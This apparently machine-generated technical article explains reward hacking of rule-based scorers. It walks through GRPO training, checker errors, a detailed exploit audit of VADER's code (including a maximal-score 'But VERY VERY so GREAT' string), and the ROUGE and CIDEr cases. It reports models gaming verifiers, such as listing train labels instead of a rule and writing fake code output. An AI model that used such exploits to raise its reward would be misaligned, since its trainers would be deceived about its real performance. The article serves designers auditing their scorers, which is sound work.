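# Reward hacking of rule-based scoring functions

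## What rule-based scorers are and why optimising them can go wrong

A rule-based scorer is a function that scores a text, or some other behaviour, using fixed, hand-written rules rather than rules learned from examples. Sentiment word lists, readability formulas and the unit tests that programmers run on their code are all examples, and some writers call such functions heuristic scorers. Each is a proxy for an intended quality that is harder to measure, such as real praise or a working program. For a long time people mostly used these scorers to describe existing texts. Since late 2024, developers of large language models have also trained models on them at scale, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, points out that "verifiable" is sometimes just a synonym for "rule-based" here. The characteristic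 failure of such training is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or make it worse.

Most rule-based scorers belong to one of five kinds, or combine several of them.

| Kind | How it computes the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Adds up fixed numbers attached to words | "great" counts +3, "awful" counts −3 |
| Formula | Puts counts into an equation | Sentence length and syllables per word give a school grade |
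| Overlap with a reference text | Counts the words or phrases two texts share | A machine translation scores by the phrases it has in common with a human one |
| Pattern match | Looks for a given string or shape | One point if the reasoning stands between two set tags |
| Programmatic checker | Runs code that returns pass or fail | Pass if a program gives the right output on ten test inputs |

A word's valence is the number a lexicon assigns to it. VADER, a widely used sentiment scorer, adds rules for negation and emphasis to its lexicon. Papers on language models usually call a programmatic checker a verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a mixture of a checker for maths answers and code, a pattern match for the tags around the model's reasoning, and a formula for the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language.

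### Measuring texts and choosing them

A lexicon that counts "great" as praise works fairly well on film reviews, because people who liked a film write "great" more often than people who didn't, and none of them were trying to get a high score from it. If a researcher labelled a thousand of these reviews by hand and found that the lexicon agreed with the labels 85% of the time, that figure would be an average over reviews written without the lexicon in mind.

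Suppose someone picks texts because they score high. Reviews that repeat "great" forty times get the highest scores, but they hardly ever occur in the labelled sample, so they had almost no effect on the 85% figure. That figure is still correct for ordinary reviews, but it provides little information about texts selected by score.

The general version of this point is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Because the law is an adage rather than a theorem, it can't be used to predict whether a particular scorer will fail under a given amount of optimisation, or how quickly.

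*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the breakdown happens in training. Let r\*(x, y) be the true quality of an output y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) the score it gets. Early in training, outputs with a high r̃ tend to have a high r\*. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind the scorer, where a high r̃ no longer reliably indicates a high r\*. This description refers to scorers learned from data. A hand-written rule has no training data, but its author wrote it with certain texts in mind and perhaps tried it on a few hundred more, and nobody has evidence of how well it works outside that range.

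A few terms make the failure easier to discuss. An exploit is a specific kind of output that scores high because of a rule and not because of its quality; the forty-fold "great" is one. A false positive is a bad output that the scorer credits. In the notation of Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, where A(c) is 1 if the checker accepts an output c and T(c) is 1 if the output is really correct, a false positive is any c with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. A false negative is a good output that the scorer rejects, as when a checker that compares strings turns down "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". False positives matter more for reward hacking, since they are the places where an optimiser can collect reward without doing the task. (Some definitions of reward hacking are stricter than the one above. Skalse and colleagues, in 2022, reserved the term for cases where the true reward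 falls.)

### What does the optimising

An optimiser is any process that selects outputs for a higher score. It can be a person, such as a copywriter who splits sentences until a readability formula gives the right grade. Splitting the sentences may or may not make the text clearer.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training, but selection alone is enough to bring out rare errors. If one output in 200 is an exploit that outscores every legitimate output, a reader who checks a single random output has a 0.5% chance of seeing an exploit. With n = 200, the chance of drawing at least one exploit, and therefore selecting one, is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

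Search goes further by building on its earlier high-scoring results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain it with the puzzle of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. The usual approach starts from a random graph, makes small changes, and keeps those that raise a score (the number of edges, minus a penalty for each forbidden shape). Their system, AlphaEvolve, does something similar with programs. A language model writes variants of the better programs found so far, fixed code runs and scores each variant, and the next round starts from the high scorers.

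Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model under training is the policy, which one can think of as a probability distribution over outputs. The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs in a short loop. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, 16 of them in DeepSeek's case. The scorer gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

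A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage somewhat more likely and answers with a negative advantage somewhat less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers pass and get 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of the four passed only because of a flaw in the checker, it gets the same +1.73 as the three correct answers, and similar answers become more likely. DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the one it started from. The penalty slows this movement whether it comes from real improvement or from exploits.

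*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that ran this loop with flawed checkers. The researchers trained two small models on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately added errors to an exact checker. One altered checker also accepted wrong answers within a set relative distance of the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all answers in a group then had the same reward, which makes every advantage zero, and learning stalled below the level reached with the exact checker. When the researchers halved the tolerated range, so that only errors on one side of the true value passed, the checker started out with fewer false positives, but the result was worse. With a checker that accepted anything containing the word "python", the result was worse still.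 The models began writing code-like text with an invented output at the end, and their real accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The experiment used planted errors on a toy task, and real checkers are messier. Still, it gives reason to doubt the common practice of judging a checker by its error rate on a fixed sample. Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly argue in *Checking the Checkers*, based on a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in training, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

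A scorer's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors affect correct or incorrect answers by chance, whatever else the answers contain, so the policy can learn nothing from them, and moderate amounts mostly slow training down. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the prompt or the output. A deterministic rule can only err systematically, because it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input. Not all such mistakes are exploitable. Gupta and Joshi find that the damage stays limited or builds up slowly when the policy cannot produce the feature that triggers the mistake. But if the policy can produce that feature, it gets the same reward each time it does so, which makes the trick easy to learn.

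False negatives also shape behaviour. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, while the other filled its answers with repeated English words, which happened to make the language detector misclassify them.

### Why designers still choose rules

Rules need little compute and no human raters, which is decisive at the volumes used in training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions a step and 16 answers a question. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, far more than human raters could read. Rules are also repeatable, so they hold two training runs a month apart to the same standard. Anyone can read the rules, so a designer can trace a text's score back to the words that produced it, which is hard to do with a neural network.

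DeepSeek also chose rules because it considered them harder to exploit than the usual alternative, a reward model, which is a neural network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. This reasoning became influential. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, in January 2025, DeepSeek-AI explained that it had kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It added that retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. For general helpfulness, where it had no rules to apply, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer exposure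 could lead to hacking.

The argument that rules resist hacking holds up rather well for maths. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. They consider it sound to choose rules for their resistance to hacking.

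The claim does not extend to rules in general, because how many exploits a rule has depends on what it checks. Matching a short answer against a key is close to a best case, since there is one right value and a model is very unlikely to produce it 5.3 million times by accident. Rules that test a proxy for quality lack this protection. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker searched for software patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the official tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. DeepSeek-AI itself conceded that reliable reward rules are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

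### Faulty rules and incomplete rules

Exploits of rule-based scorers come from rules that are either faulty or incomplete. A faulty rule does not do what its designer intended. An incomplete rule works exactly as written but leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure.

Ray collected mundane bugs in rule-based checkers. One maths checker takes the first number anywhere in a response as the answer, so a response can pass by mentioning the right value first, even if it concludes with a wrong one. One code checker accepts a program that prints the expected text instead of a function that returns it. Ray then ran a simple search over response templates, guided only by the reward. Against the buggy maths checker, the search reached an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter reference checker accepted only 15% of the same responses. The search picked from a fixed pool of templates that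 included bad ones, so the result doesn't show how often a language model would think of the trick unaided. It does show that such a bug can be found without access to the checker's code. Mature software can have faults too. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, apparently because its tolerance is set as a fraction of the answer.

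Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give an example of an incomplete scoring rule in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models a set of toy trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains which is which. In the smallest version, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A checker that tests only whether the answer labels every train correctly will accept this, but it will also accept "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which gives no general rule. GPT-5 and Olmo3, both trained with RLVR, submitted lists of this kind on some tasks, mostly the harder ones. The checker had no bug, but its specification covered only the labels and omitted the generalisation that the task was meant to test.

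Formal proof has the same gap. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi note, it cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem.

One way to tell the faults apart is to write down in plain words what the rule should check. The rule is faulty if it rewards an output that violates this description, and incomplete if it rewards a bad output that satisfies it. Some cases can be hard to classify. Ray lists "runs visible tests only" among the bugs, although a test suite that runs properly but covers too few inputs seems better described as incomplete. The score alone also doesn't show which fault is present. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, mentions both a weak test suite and a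 defect in the scoring system as possible sources of an apparently perfect score.

The distinction between faulty and incomplete rules matters mostly for repair. A programmer can fix a faulty rule by comparing the code with its description. To fix an incomplete rule, someone has to notice what is missing and find a way to compute it, which may be impossible for something like sincere praise.

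## Reading the rules for exploits, with a sentiment scorer as the example

Anyone with a scorer's source code can find many of its exploits before training a model on it, by reading the code and doing some arithmetic. VADER is a good example because its code is short and public. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) introduced it in *VADER* as a tool for measuring how positive or negative tweets and other short texts are. Hutto, Klein and colleagues adapted it in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* for NLTK, a free Python library for language processing. The scores below follow the NLTK code as of May 2026. Suppose a designer wants a model to write restaurant reviews that contain real praise, and uses VADER's score as the reward.

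### How VADER computes a score

VADER starts from a lexicon of about 7,500 words, emoticons and slang terms. Ten people rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the average became its valence. "Good" has a valence of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A word outside the lexicon counts as 0, so a complaint that contains only such words scores 0. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the lexicon file also stores how much the ten raters disagreed, but the algorithm uses only the average.

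The code splits the text at spaces, strips punctuation from the words and drops one-letter words such as "I" and "a". For each remaining word in the lexicon, it checks the three preceding words, nearest first, and adjusts the valence. A few more adjustments apply to the text as a whole.

| Rule | What the code does | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifiers | "Very" directly before a lexicon word moves its valence 0.293 further from zero. From two words away the effect is 0.278, and from three words away 0.264. "Slightly" and "hardly" move it towards zero by the same amounts. | Average change in human ratings when a tweet gained an intensifier |
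| Negation | Each negator ("not", "never", "isn't") among the three words before multiplies the valence by −0.74. | A three-word window caught nearly 90% of negations in a sample of tweets. The code gives no source for −0.74. |
| Capitals | A lexicon word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, provided that other words are not in capitals. | Average change in human ratings |
| "But" | Valences before the first "but" count half, and those after it count 1.5 times. | A round 50% each way |
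| Exclamation marks | Each one moves the total 0.292 further from zero, up to four. | Average change in human ratings for the first mark |
| Question marks | Two or three add 0.18 each in the same way, and four or more add 0.96 altogether. | A code comment calls the numbers empirical |

There are also small rules for "least" and for a handful of idioms, such as "the bomb", which counts +3. The code adds up all the adjusted valences and the punctuation bonus to get a sum s, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

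score = s / √(s² + 15)

"The food was good" has a sum of 1.9 and a score of 0.44. vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* lists the same result, 0.4404, for "The book was good." In "The food was very good!", "very" adds 0.293 and the exclamation mark adds 0.292, which raises the sum to 2.485 and the score to 0.54. For "The food was not very good", the code first adds the intensifier and then multiplies by −0.74. The sum is −1.62 and the score is −0.39, which is appropriate for a mild complaint.

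### What the validation covers

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,000 tweets from Twitter's public timeline, plus 200 that they had written themselves. Twenty people rated how positive or negative each tweet was. VADER's scores had a correlation of r = 0.881 with the average human rating, while the figure for individual raters was 0.888. The researchers also sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, with cut-offs at +0.05 and −0.05. VADER reached an F1 score of 0.96 on this task and individual raters 0.84. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

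These results are strong enough that someone tracking opinion on social media could reasonably rely on them. They are much less useful to the designer with the restaurant reviews, because nobody wrote the timeline tweets to get a high VADER score.

The negation window shows the difference. If it catches nearly 90% of negations, the ones it misses lower accuracy only slightly on a collection of tweets, where most sentences contain no negation. But that miss rate depends on how people on Twitter phrase their negations, and a model that gets more reward for phrasings outside the window can use them every time.

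The constants have a similarly narrow basis. To measure them, Hutto and Gilbert took 30 tweets and wrote variations of each, such as "Yay. Another good phone interview." and "Yay! Another extremely good phone interview!" Thirty people then rated the variations, mixed in with 800 other tweets. The experiment shows that one added intensifier makes an ordinary tweet sound about 0.293 points more positive, but not what ten intensifiers do or how readers take an intensifier in a sentence that makes no sense. The 200 tweets that Hutto and Gilbert wrote for the final test were also meant to check grammatical emphasis, so they were closer to testing each rule in its proper use than to trying to break it.

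The code also departs from the measurements in one place. Raters gave 0.291 points more for a first exclamation mark, but only 0.215 for a second and 0.208 for a third. The NLTK version adds 0.292 for every mark up to the fourth. Three marks are worth 0.876 in the code and 0.714 in the experiment, which did not test a fourth. The difference hardly matters for ordinary tweets, but when the score is used as a reward, it gives more credit for punctuation than the raters' responses justify.

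### Exploits in the negation rule

"The food was not horrible" scores 0.43, almost the same as "The food was good". The code multiplies −2.5 by −0.74 and gets +1.85. vaderSentiment reports the same 0.431 for "At least it isn't a horrible book." Most people would hear faint praise in both sentences, or none. The multiplication also means that a harsher word after "not" produces a higher score. The rule reverses the polarity, as intended, but doesn't account for the fact that denying one extreme does not assert the other.

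The three-word window gives a more obvious exploit. In "It was not in any way very good", four words separate "not" from "good". The code checks only "very", "way" and "any", finds an intensifier and no negator, and computes 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193. The final score is +0.49, higher than for "The food was good". Again the rule is incomplete, because it covers only part of how English negation works.

The window also ignores sentence boundaries, since the code has already removed the full stops. Consider this review: "Will we go back? We will not. Horrible food." The word before "Horrible" is the "not" of the previous sentence, so the code treats it as "not horrible" and gives +0.43. This error is easier to exploit than the long-distance one, because a model would only need to end a sentence with "not" and start the next with an insult. The rule is again incomplete, since the published description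 covers the three preceding words but does not mention sentence boundaries.

The code doesn't apply the multiplication to some negations. Its list of negators contains "none", "nothing" and "nowhere" but neither "no" nor "nobody", so "Nobody could call the food good" gets the full 0.44. If the rule is supposed to reverse the valence after any negative word, the list is faulty. The code does include "hardly", but only as a word that weakens valence, like "slightly". "The food was hardly good" therefore loses 0.293 from its valence and still scores +0.38, the same score vaderSentiment gives a book that was "kind of good". Here the rule is incomplete, because it only weakens "good", while "hardly good" usually means "bad".

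### Exploits from coding faults

The exploits described so far follow from the design of the rules. Others come from mistakes in the code, and a reader who knows only the published description would miss them.

The first is a misplaced "or". "The food has never been so good" is praise even though it contains "never", so the code has an exception for "never" together with "so" or "this". It multiplies the valence by 1.25 instead of reversing it. When the negator stands three words before the sentiment word, the condition should read:

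"never" three words back, and ("so" or "this" two words back, or "so" or "this" one word back)

With the brackets as they are in the code by Hutto and colleagues, it reads:

("never" three words back, and "so" or "this" two words back), or "so" or "this" one word back

A "so" directly before the sentiment word therefore triggers the exception, with or without "never". The code then skips the "else" branch, which tests for other negators three words back.

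"The food was not remotely so good" meets this condition. The "so" adds 0.293 to 1.9, and the exception multiplies the result by 1.25, which makes 2.74 and a score of +0.58. "The food was so good" gets the same score. With the brackets in the right place, the "not" would have reversed the valence and the score would be −0.39. The exploit only works when the negator is three words before "good". In "The food was not so good" the "not" is two words before it, where a different line handles it correctly, and the score is −0.46. The exploit can also be combined with gaps in the list of negators. "Nobody would call this good" is natural English, but "nobody" isn't on the list, so the sentence gets 1.9 × 1.25 = 2.375, or +0.52.

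The other mistake affects repeated words. To check the words before "good", the code finds its position by searching the text for "good", and the search always returns the first occurrence. Every later "good" then gets the same valence as the first, whatever words come before it.

Each "good" in "The food was good. Not good, not good, not good." counts 1.9, because the code checks the same three words, "The food was", for negation each time. The total is 7.6 and the score is 0.89.

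Even with a correct search, this text would score positive. The second "good" counts −1.41. The third and fourth each have a "not" directly before them and another three words back, so the code multiplies by −0.74 twice and gets +1.04 for each. The four values sum to 2.57, which gives a score of +0.55. Two separate errors therefore support this exploit: a faulty search, and an incomplete window that treats a repeated negation as a double negative. A shorter text, "The food was good. Not good.", isolates the search error better. It scores 0.70 in NLTK and would score 0.13 with correct positions.

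The faulty search can also penalize an honest writer. "The food was not good. The service was good." scores −0.59 because both occurrences of "good" count as negated; the correct score is +0.13. A model trained on this reward might learn to put an unnegated "good" early in the text, or it might learn to avoid repeating itself after a criticism, which would look like a style choice. The search is case-sensitive, so "Good" and "good" have separate first occurrences.

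Two smaller faults came up in the same reading:

- "The food was HARDLY good" scores 0.52, more than "The food was good". The code subtracts 0.293 for "hardly" and then adds 0.733 because it is in capitals, so emphasising the reservation turns it into a compliment.
- "The food was not the bomb" scores 0.61. The code reverses the valence of "bomb" because of the "not", but the idiom rule comes later and overwrites the result with +3.

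Both rules are faulty, but not every fault helps an optimiser. "Kind of" should weaken the word that follows it, but the code subtracts 0.293 from negative valences too, so "kind of horrible" scores −0.58, lower than "horrible" at −0.54. Someone who wanted low scores could use this, but it is only an inaccuracy when the designer rewards praise.

### Does the authors' own package have these faults?

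NLTK's code is an adaptation, and adapting it could have introduced the faults. The evidence on whether vaderSentiment, the authors' own Python package, has the same faults is indirect, and it differs for the two main ones.

The evidence suggests that the misplaced "or" comes from the original code. *vader_sentiment 0.1.0*, on Docs.rs, translates the VADER package into the programming language Rust, and its condition for "so" and "this" has the same error in a slightly wider form. The same slip is unlikely to have occurred independently in two adaptations. A version in the language R is weak evidence against this. Roehrick, in *Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner (VADER)*, names VADER's Python file as the original code, but the R code, *R/vader_sentiment_word.R*, has the brackets in the right place. Roehrick's list of changes doesn't mention the brackets, but the list is described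 as incomplete, so Roehrick probably corrected the error without listing it. The R code also supports the reading of what the line should do.

The search for repeated words is harder to settle. The Rust and R versions both track each word's position, so they don't have the fault. But in January 2019 a user reported suspicious results on the authors' own project page, in GitHub's *Incorrect results for sentences containing negations* (2019). One sentence, "Not the worst ever but definitely worst this year", scored +0.879 with a negative share of 0.0. None of the three words before the second "worst" is a negator, so a correct program would have counted that "worst" as negative. The zero is consistent with a program that gave it the reversed valence of the first "worst". The user didn't say which version produced the result, and may have been using NLTK. An older release of the authors' package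 may well have had the fault, and a later one may have fixed it.

Someone about to use the package can test an installed copy with two sentences, without resolving the history. "The food was not remotely so good" should score about −0.39. If it scores +0.58, the copy has the misplaced "or". "The food was good. Not good." should score about 0.13, and a copy that gives 0.70 has the faulty search. The test is worth repeating after every update, because a new version can alter the reward even if the designer's own code stays the same.

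### Exploits that need no negation

The negation exploits make criticism score like praise. A model that can write any text has easier ways to score high. The simplest is repetition, because the code doesn't limit the sum.

| Text | Sum s | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The food was good. | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| The food was good??? | 2.44 | 0.53 |
| But the food was good. | 2.85 | 0.59 |
| "great", once | 3.10 | 0.62 |
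| "great", three times | 9.30 | 0.92 |
| "great", ten times | 31.00 | 0.99 |

Dividing the sum s by √(s² + 15) keeps the score below 1, but each extra "great" still raises it. According to a comment in the code, 15 approximates the maximum expected value. A short tweet's sum rarely goes much above that, but ten repetitions of "great" add up to twice as much.

GRPO still reinforces adding repetitions after the score curve flattens, because it scales rewards by their spread within the group. Going from ten repetitions to twelve raises the score by only 0.002, but if half the answers in a group contain ten "great"s and half contain twelve, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half had scored 1. The size of the gap doesn't matter in best-of-n sampling either, because only the order of the scores counts.

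Repetition exploits an incomplete rule. The rule adds the correct valence for each word but doesn't account for the fact that repeating praise ten times doesn't make it ten times as strong. A long, sincere review with twenty positive words also scores close to 1, so among long texts the score mostly reflects how many positive words there are. vaderSentiment recommends splitting longer texts into sentences and scoring each one separately. Averaging those scores would stop a model from gaining by adding similar sentences, but the model could still gain by repeating words within each sentence.

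The rule for "but" is incomplete too. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", an example from Hutto and Gilbert, the second half does dominate a reader's impression, and VADER gives −0.49. The rule relies on writers putting their real opinion after "but", and a model can put anything there. "The food was horrible and the service was horrible, but the view was great" has a sum of −1.25 − 1.25 + 4.65 = 2.15 and a score of +0.49. Even with three "horrible"s before "but", one "great" after it gives +0.23. The code applies the 1.5 to everything after the first "but", including later sentences, so a model can also start the review with "But", which halves nothing and raises the value of every positive word by 50%.

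Question marks raise the score because the rule treats them as emphasis. That may be right for "Isn't this great???", but in "The food was good???" they express doubt, and the score still rises from 0.44 to 0.53. The code counts the marks as intended, but the rule is incomplete because it doesn't account for how they affect the meaning.

The scorer has a bug in how it handles exclamation marks, which works against the writer. "The food was good!!!" scores 0.58, but "The food was good!!!!" scores 0. When the code strips punctuation from words, it only recognises runs of up to three exclamation marks, so with four it looks for "good!!!!" in the lexicon and doesn't find it. An optimiser could easily get around this false negative by putting a space before the four marks. The code then finds "good", counts all four marks, and gives 0.62. A designer who saw the odd spacing in a model's output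 might take it for a formatting quirk, when in fact the model had learned it from the reward.

### A reading procedure for any scorer

The exploits above came from going through the code with the same few questions, and the questions work for other scorers as well.

1. List everything that raises the score. For VADER the list includes positive words, negated negative words, intensifiers, capitals, "but" and some punctuation. For a programmatic checker it is the set of conditions under which the code returns a pass. The list should come from the code, since the published description of VADER contains neither the misplaced "or" nor the faulty search. It helps to note the order of the operations too. The exploit with "not the bomb" exists only because one rule overwrites the result of another.

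2. For each rule, write down what information it ignores. VADER's lexicon ignores the sense in which a writer uses a word, the negation window ignores full stops, and the question mark rule ignores whether the writer is excited or doubtful. Each omission suggests a test sentence: keep what the rule measures and change what it ignores until the text is bad. This step mostly finds incomplete rules. To find faulty ones, work out a few scores by hand from the description and compare them with the program's output.

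3. Look for sums without a limit and windows of a fixed size. An unlimited sum rewards repetition. A fixed window invites a writer to move the inconvenient word just outside it, or to move a helpful one in from the next sentence. Related things to look for are exceptions that switch off another test, searches that stop at the first match, and lists that someone compiled by hand. Ray's maths checker, which took the first number in a response as the answer, would turn up at this point.

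4. Write the cheapest output that gets the maximum score, ignoring quality altogether. Then ask whether anything in the task would stop a model from producing it.

The last step is worth carrying out in full, because rules can combine in ways that are hard to see one at a time. NLTK rounds VADER's score to four decimals, so a sum of about 387.3 is enough for a perfect 1.0000. Repeating the word "great" 125 times reaches that sum. A shorter text starts with "But VERY VERY so GREAT". In this position "GREAT" gets a bonus for capitals, three intensifier bonuses (two of them enlarged by capitals), the factor of 1.25 from the misplaced "or" and the factor of 1.5 from "But". Its valence rises from 3.1 to 11.3. Because of the faulty search, every further "GREAT" has the same value, so 35 in total are enough, and the resulting 39-word text doesn't mention food.

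Writing out the maximum also helps to rank the exploits. Without other constraints, a model rewarded by VADER is unlikely to learn to write "not remotely so good", since "great great great" is simpler and scores higher. If another check requires the review to report accurately that the food was bad, empty praise fails that check, and the best remaining option is criticism that VADER scores as positive, such as "Nobody would call this good". So the designer should look for the maximum of the complete reward. For instance, DeepSeek's formula for the share of target-language words, taken alone, gives full marks to reasoning that consists of one word in the right language. When combined with a check of the final answer, the same reasoning earns a high total reward only if the answer is still correct, which on hard problems it often won't be.

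## What happened when published text formulas became targets

Reading a scorer's rules shows which exploits are possible, but not which ones an optimiser will find or how much damage they will do. Researchers, companies and students have already optimised text for several published formulas, and these cases help show both. Most of the machine-learning results below are historical, dating from 2017 to 2021 and coming from models far weaker than current ones, but the formulas are still in use.

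### Summaries trained on word overlap

ROUGE is a family of formulas for grading an automatic summary by comparing it with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. If the reference is "The storm closed the airport" and a model writes "The airport closed", all three of the model's words occur in the reference, so precision is 3/3. They cover three of the reference's five words, so recall is 3/5, and the F1 score combines the two into 0.75. ROUGE-L counts only the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order. In this example, that series is "the airport", which gives an F1 score of 0.50.

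"The airport closed the storm" scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1 against the reference "The storm closed the airport" because both sentences use exactly the same words. It still scores 0.60 on ROUGE-L. Neither formula checks whether a sentence is grammatical or true.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher used ROUGE-L as a reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). They trained three versions of a small neural network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first version only learned to predict the next word of human-written summaries. The second started from the first and continued with reinforcement learning alone. For each article, it wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most likely word, and training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score. The third version combined both objectives. Five raters then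 graded the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written each one.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability (human) | Relevance (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained with only the ROUGE-L reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst human ratings. Its most common fault was a series of short, broken-off sentences towards the end of its summaries. One summary of a motor race ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and several shorter fragments. That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the next-word model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

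The formula may explain why fragments raise the score. If m words match, the summary has c words and the reference has r, then F1 = 2m/(c + r). One more word raises c by 1, and raises m by 1 if it matches. The extra word therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is above m/(c + r), which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L score of 0.39, a chance of about 20% is enough. Words like "in" and "the" could easily reach that, whether or not they belong to a finished sentence. This explanation isn't in the paper, and it assumes that the reward was the same F1 version the researchers used for their results. But it fits their observation that when they tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

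The combined objective kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and got the best ratings from people. So a flawed formula can be a useful reward if something else in the training keeps the text fluent. Here that was a large set of human-written summaries, which a designer who has only a formula won't have.

Paulus and colleagues don't report how much the ratings varied, so the difference between 7.04 and 6.76 might be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall of more than two and a half points in readability. During testing, the researchers also blocked the models from repeating any three-word sequence, so the raters may have seen less repetition than the reward had trained the models to produce.

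Later work tried adding more rewards. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined a reward for logical entailment with a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight. Raters found the resulting summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier model. They did not compare them with summaries from a model trained on ROUGE alone, so it is unclear whether the new rewards repaired the damage from ROUGE.

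### A caption formula changed in advance

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) proposed a formula for grading image captions against captions written by people, and tried to deal with gaming before it happened. The formula gives each word a weight of log(N/d), where N is the number of images in the collection and d is the number of images whose reference captions contain the word. A word that appears in the reference captions of every image, such as "a", gets a weight of 0. The formula then turns each caption into a list of weighted word counts and computes the cosine similarity between the graded caption's list and a reference caption's list, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

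Take the reference "a bald eagle on a branch", with weights of 2 for "bald", 2 for "eagle", 1 for "branch" and 0 for the rest. A model is sure about the eagle but not about what it is sitting on, and writes "a bald eagle on a rope". If "rope" also has a weight of 2, the similarity is

(2×2 + 2×2) / (√(2² + 2² + 1²) × √(2² + 2² + 2²)) = 8 / (3 × 3.46) = 0.77

If the model writes "bald eagle" three times in a row and changes nothing else, the similarity rises to 0.92 because the wrong word now makes up a smaller share of the caption. The full formula averages this calculation over sequences of one to four words, and the gain is smaller for the longer sequences because the repetition creates odd pairs such as "eagle bald".

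Vedantam and colleagues noticed that repeating words in which a model had high confidence sometimes raised the score, and they published a modified version, CIDEr-D, in the same paper. It makes three changes:

- It no longer reduces words to their stems, so "fishes" and "fishing" stop counting as the same word and a caption needs the correct form.
- It multiplies the similarity by a penalty for length, e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in words between the caption and the reference.
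- It credits a word or phrase only as often as the reference contains it. Without this limit, a model could get around the length penalty by repeating a safe word until the caption had the right length.

In the eagle example, the last change cuts the score of the repetitive caption from 0.92 to 0.31, because the extra eagles still count in the denominator but no longer in the numerator. The length penalty lowers it further to 0.24. The caption with one eagle keeps its 0.77. (CIDEr-D also multiplies everything by 10, which makes no difference here.)

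The evidence that CIDEr-D resists gaming is weaker than the evidence that CIDEr works on ordinary captions. CIDEr agreed with human judges on which of two captions was closer to the references in 84% of pairs, but nobody had written those captions to score high. For CIDEr-D, Vedantam and colleagues report some examples and a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original formula, which shows that the changes did little harm on ordinary text. They did not train a model on either version to see what it would exploit. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) nevertheless adopted CIDEr-D for a public evaluation server, citing its robustness to gaming.

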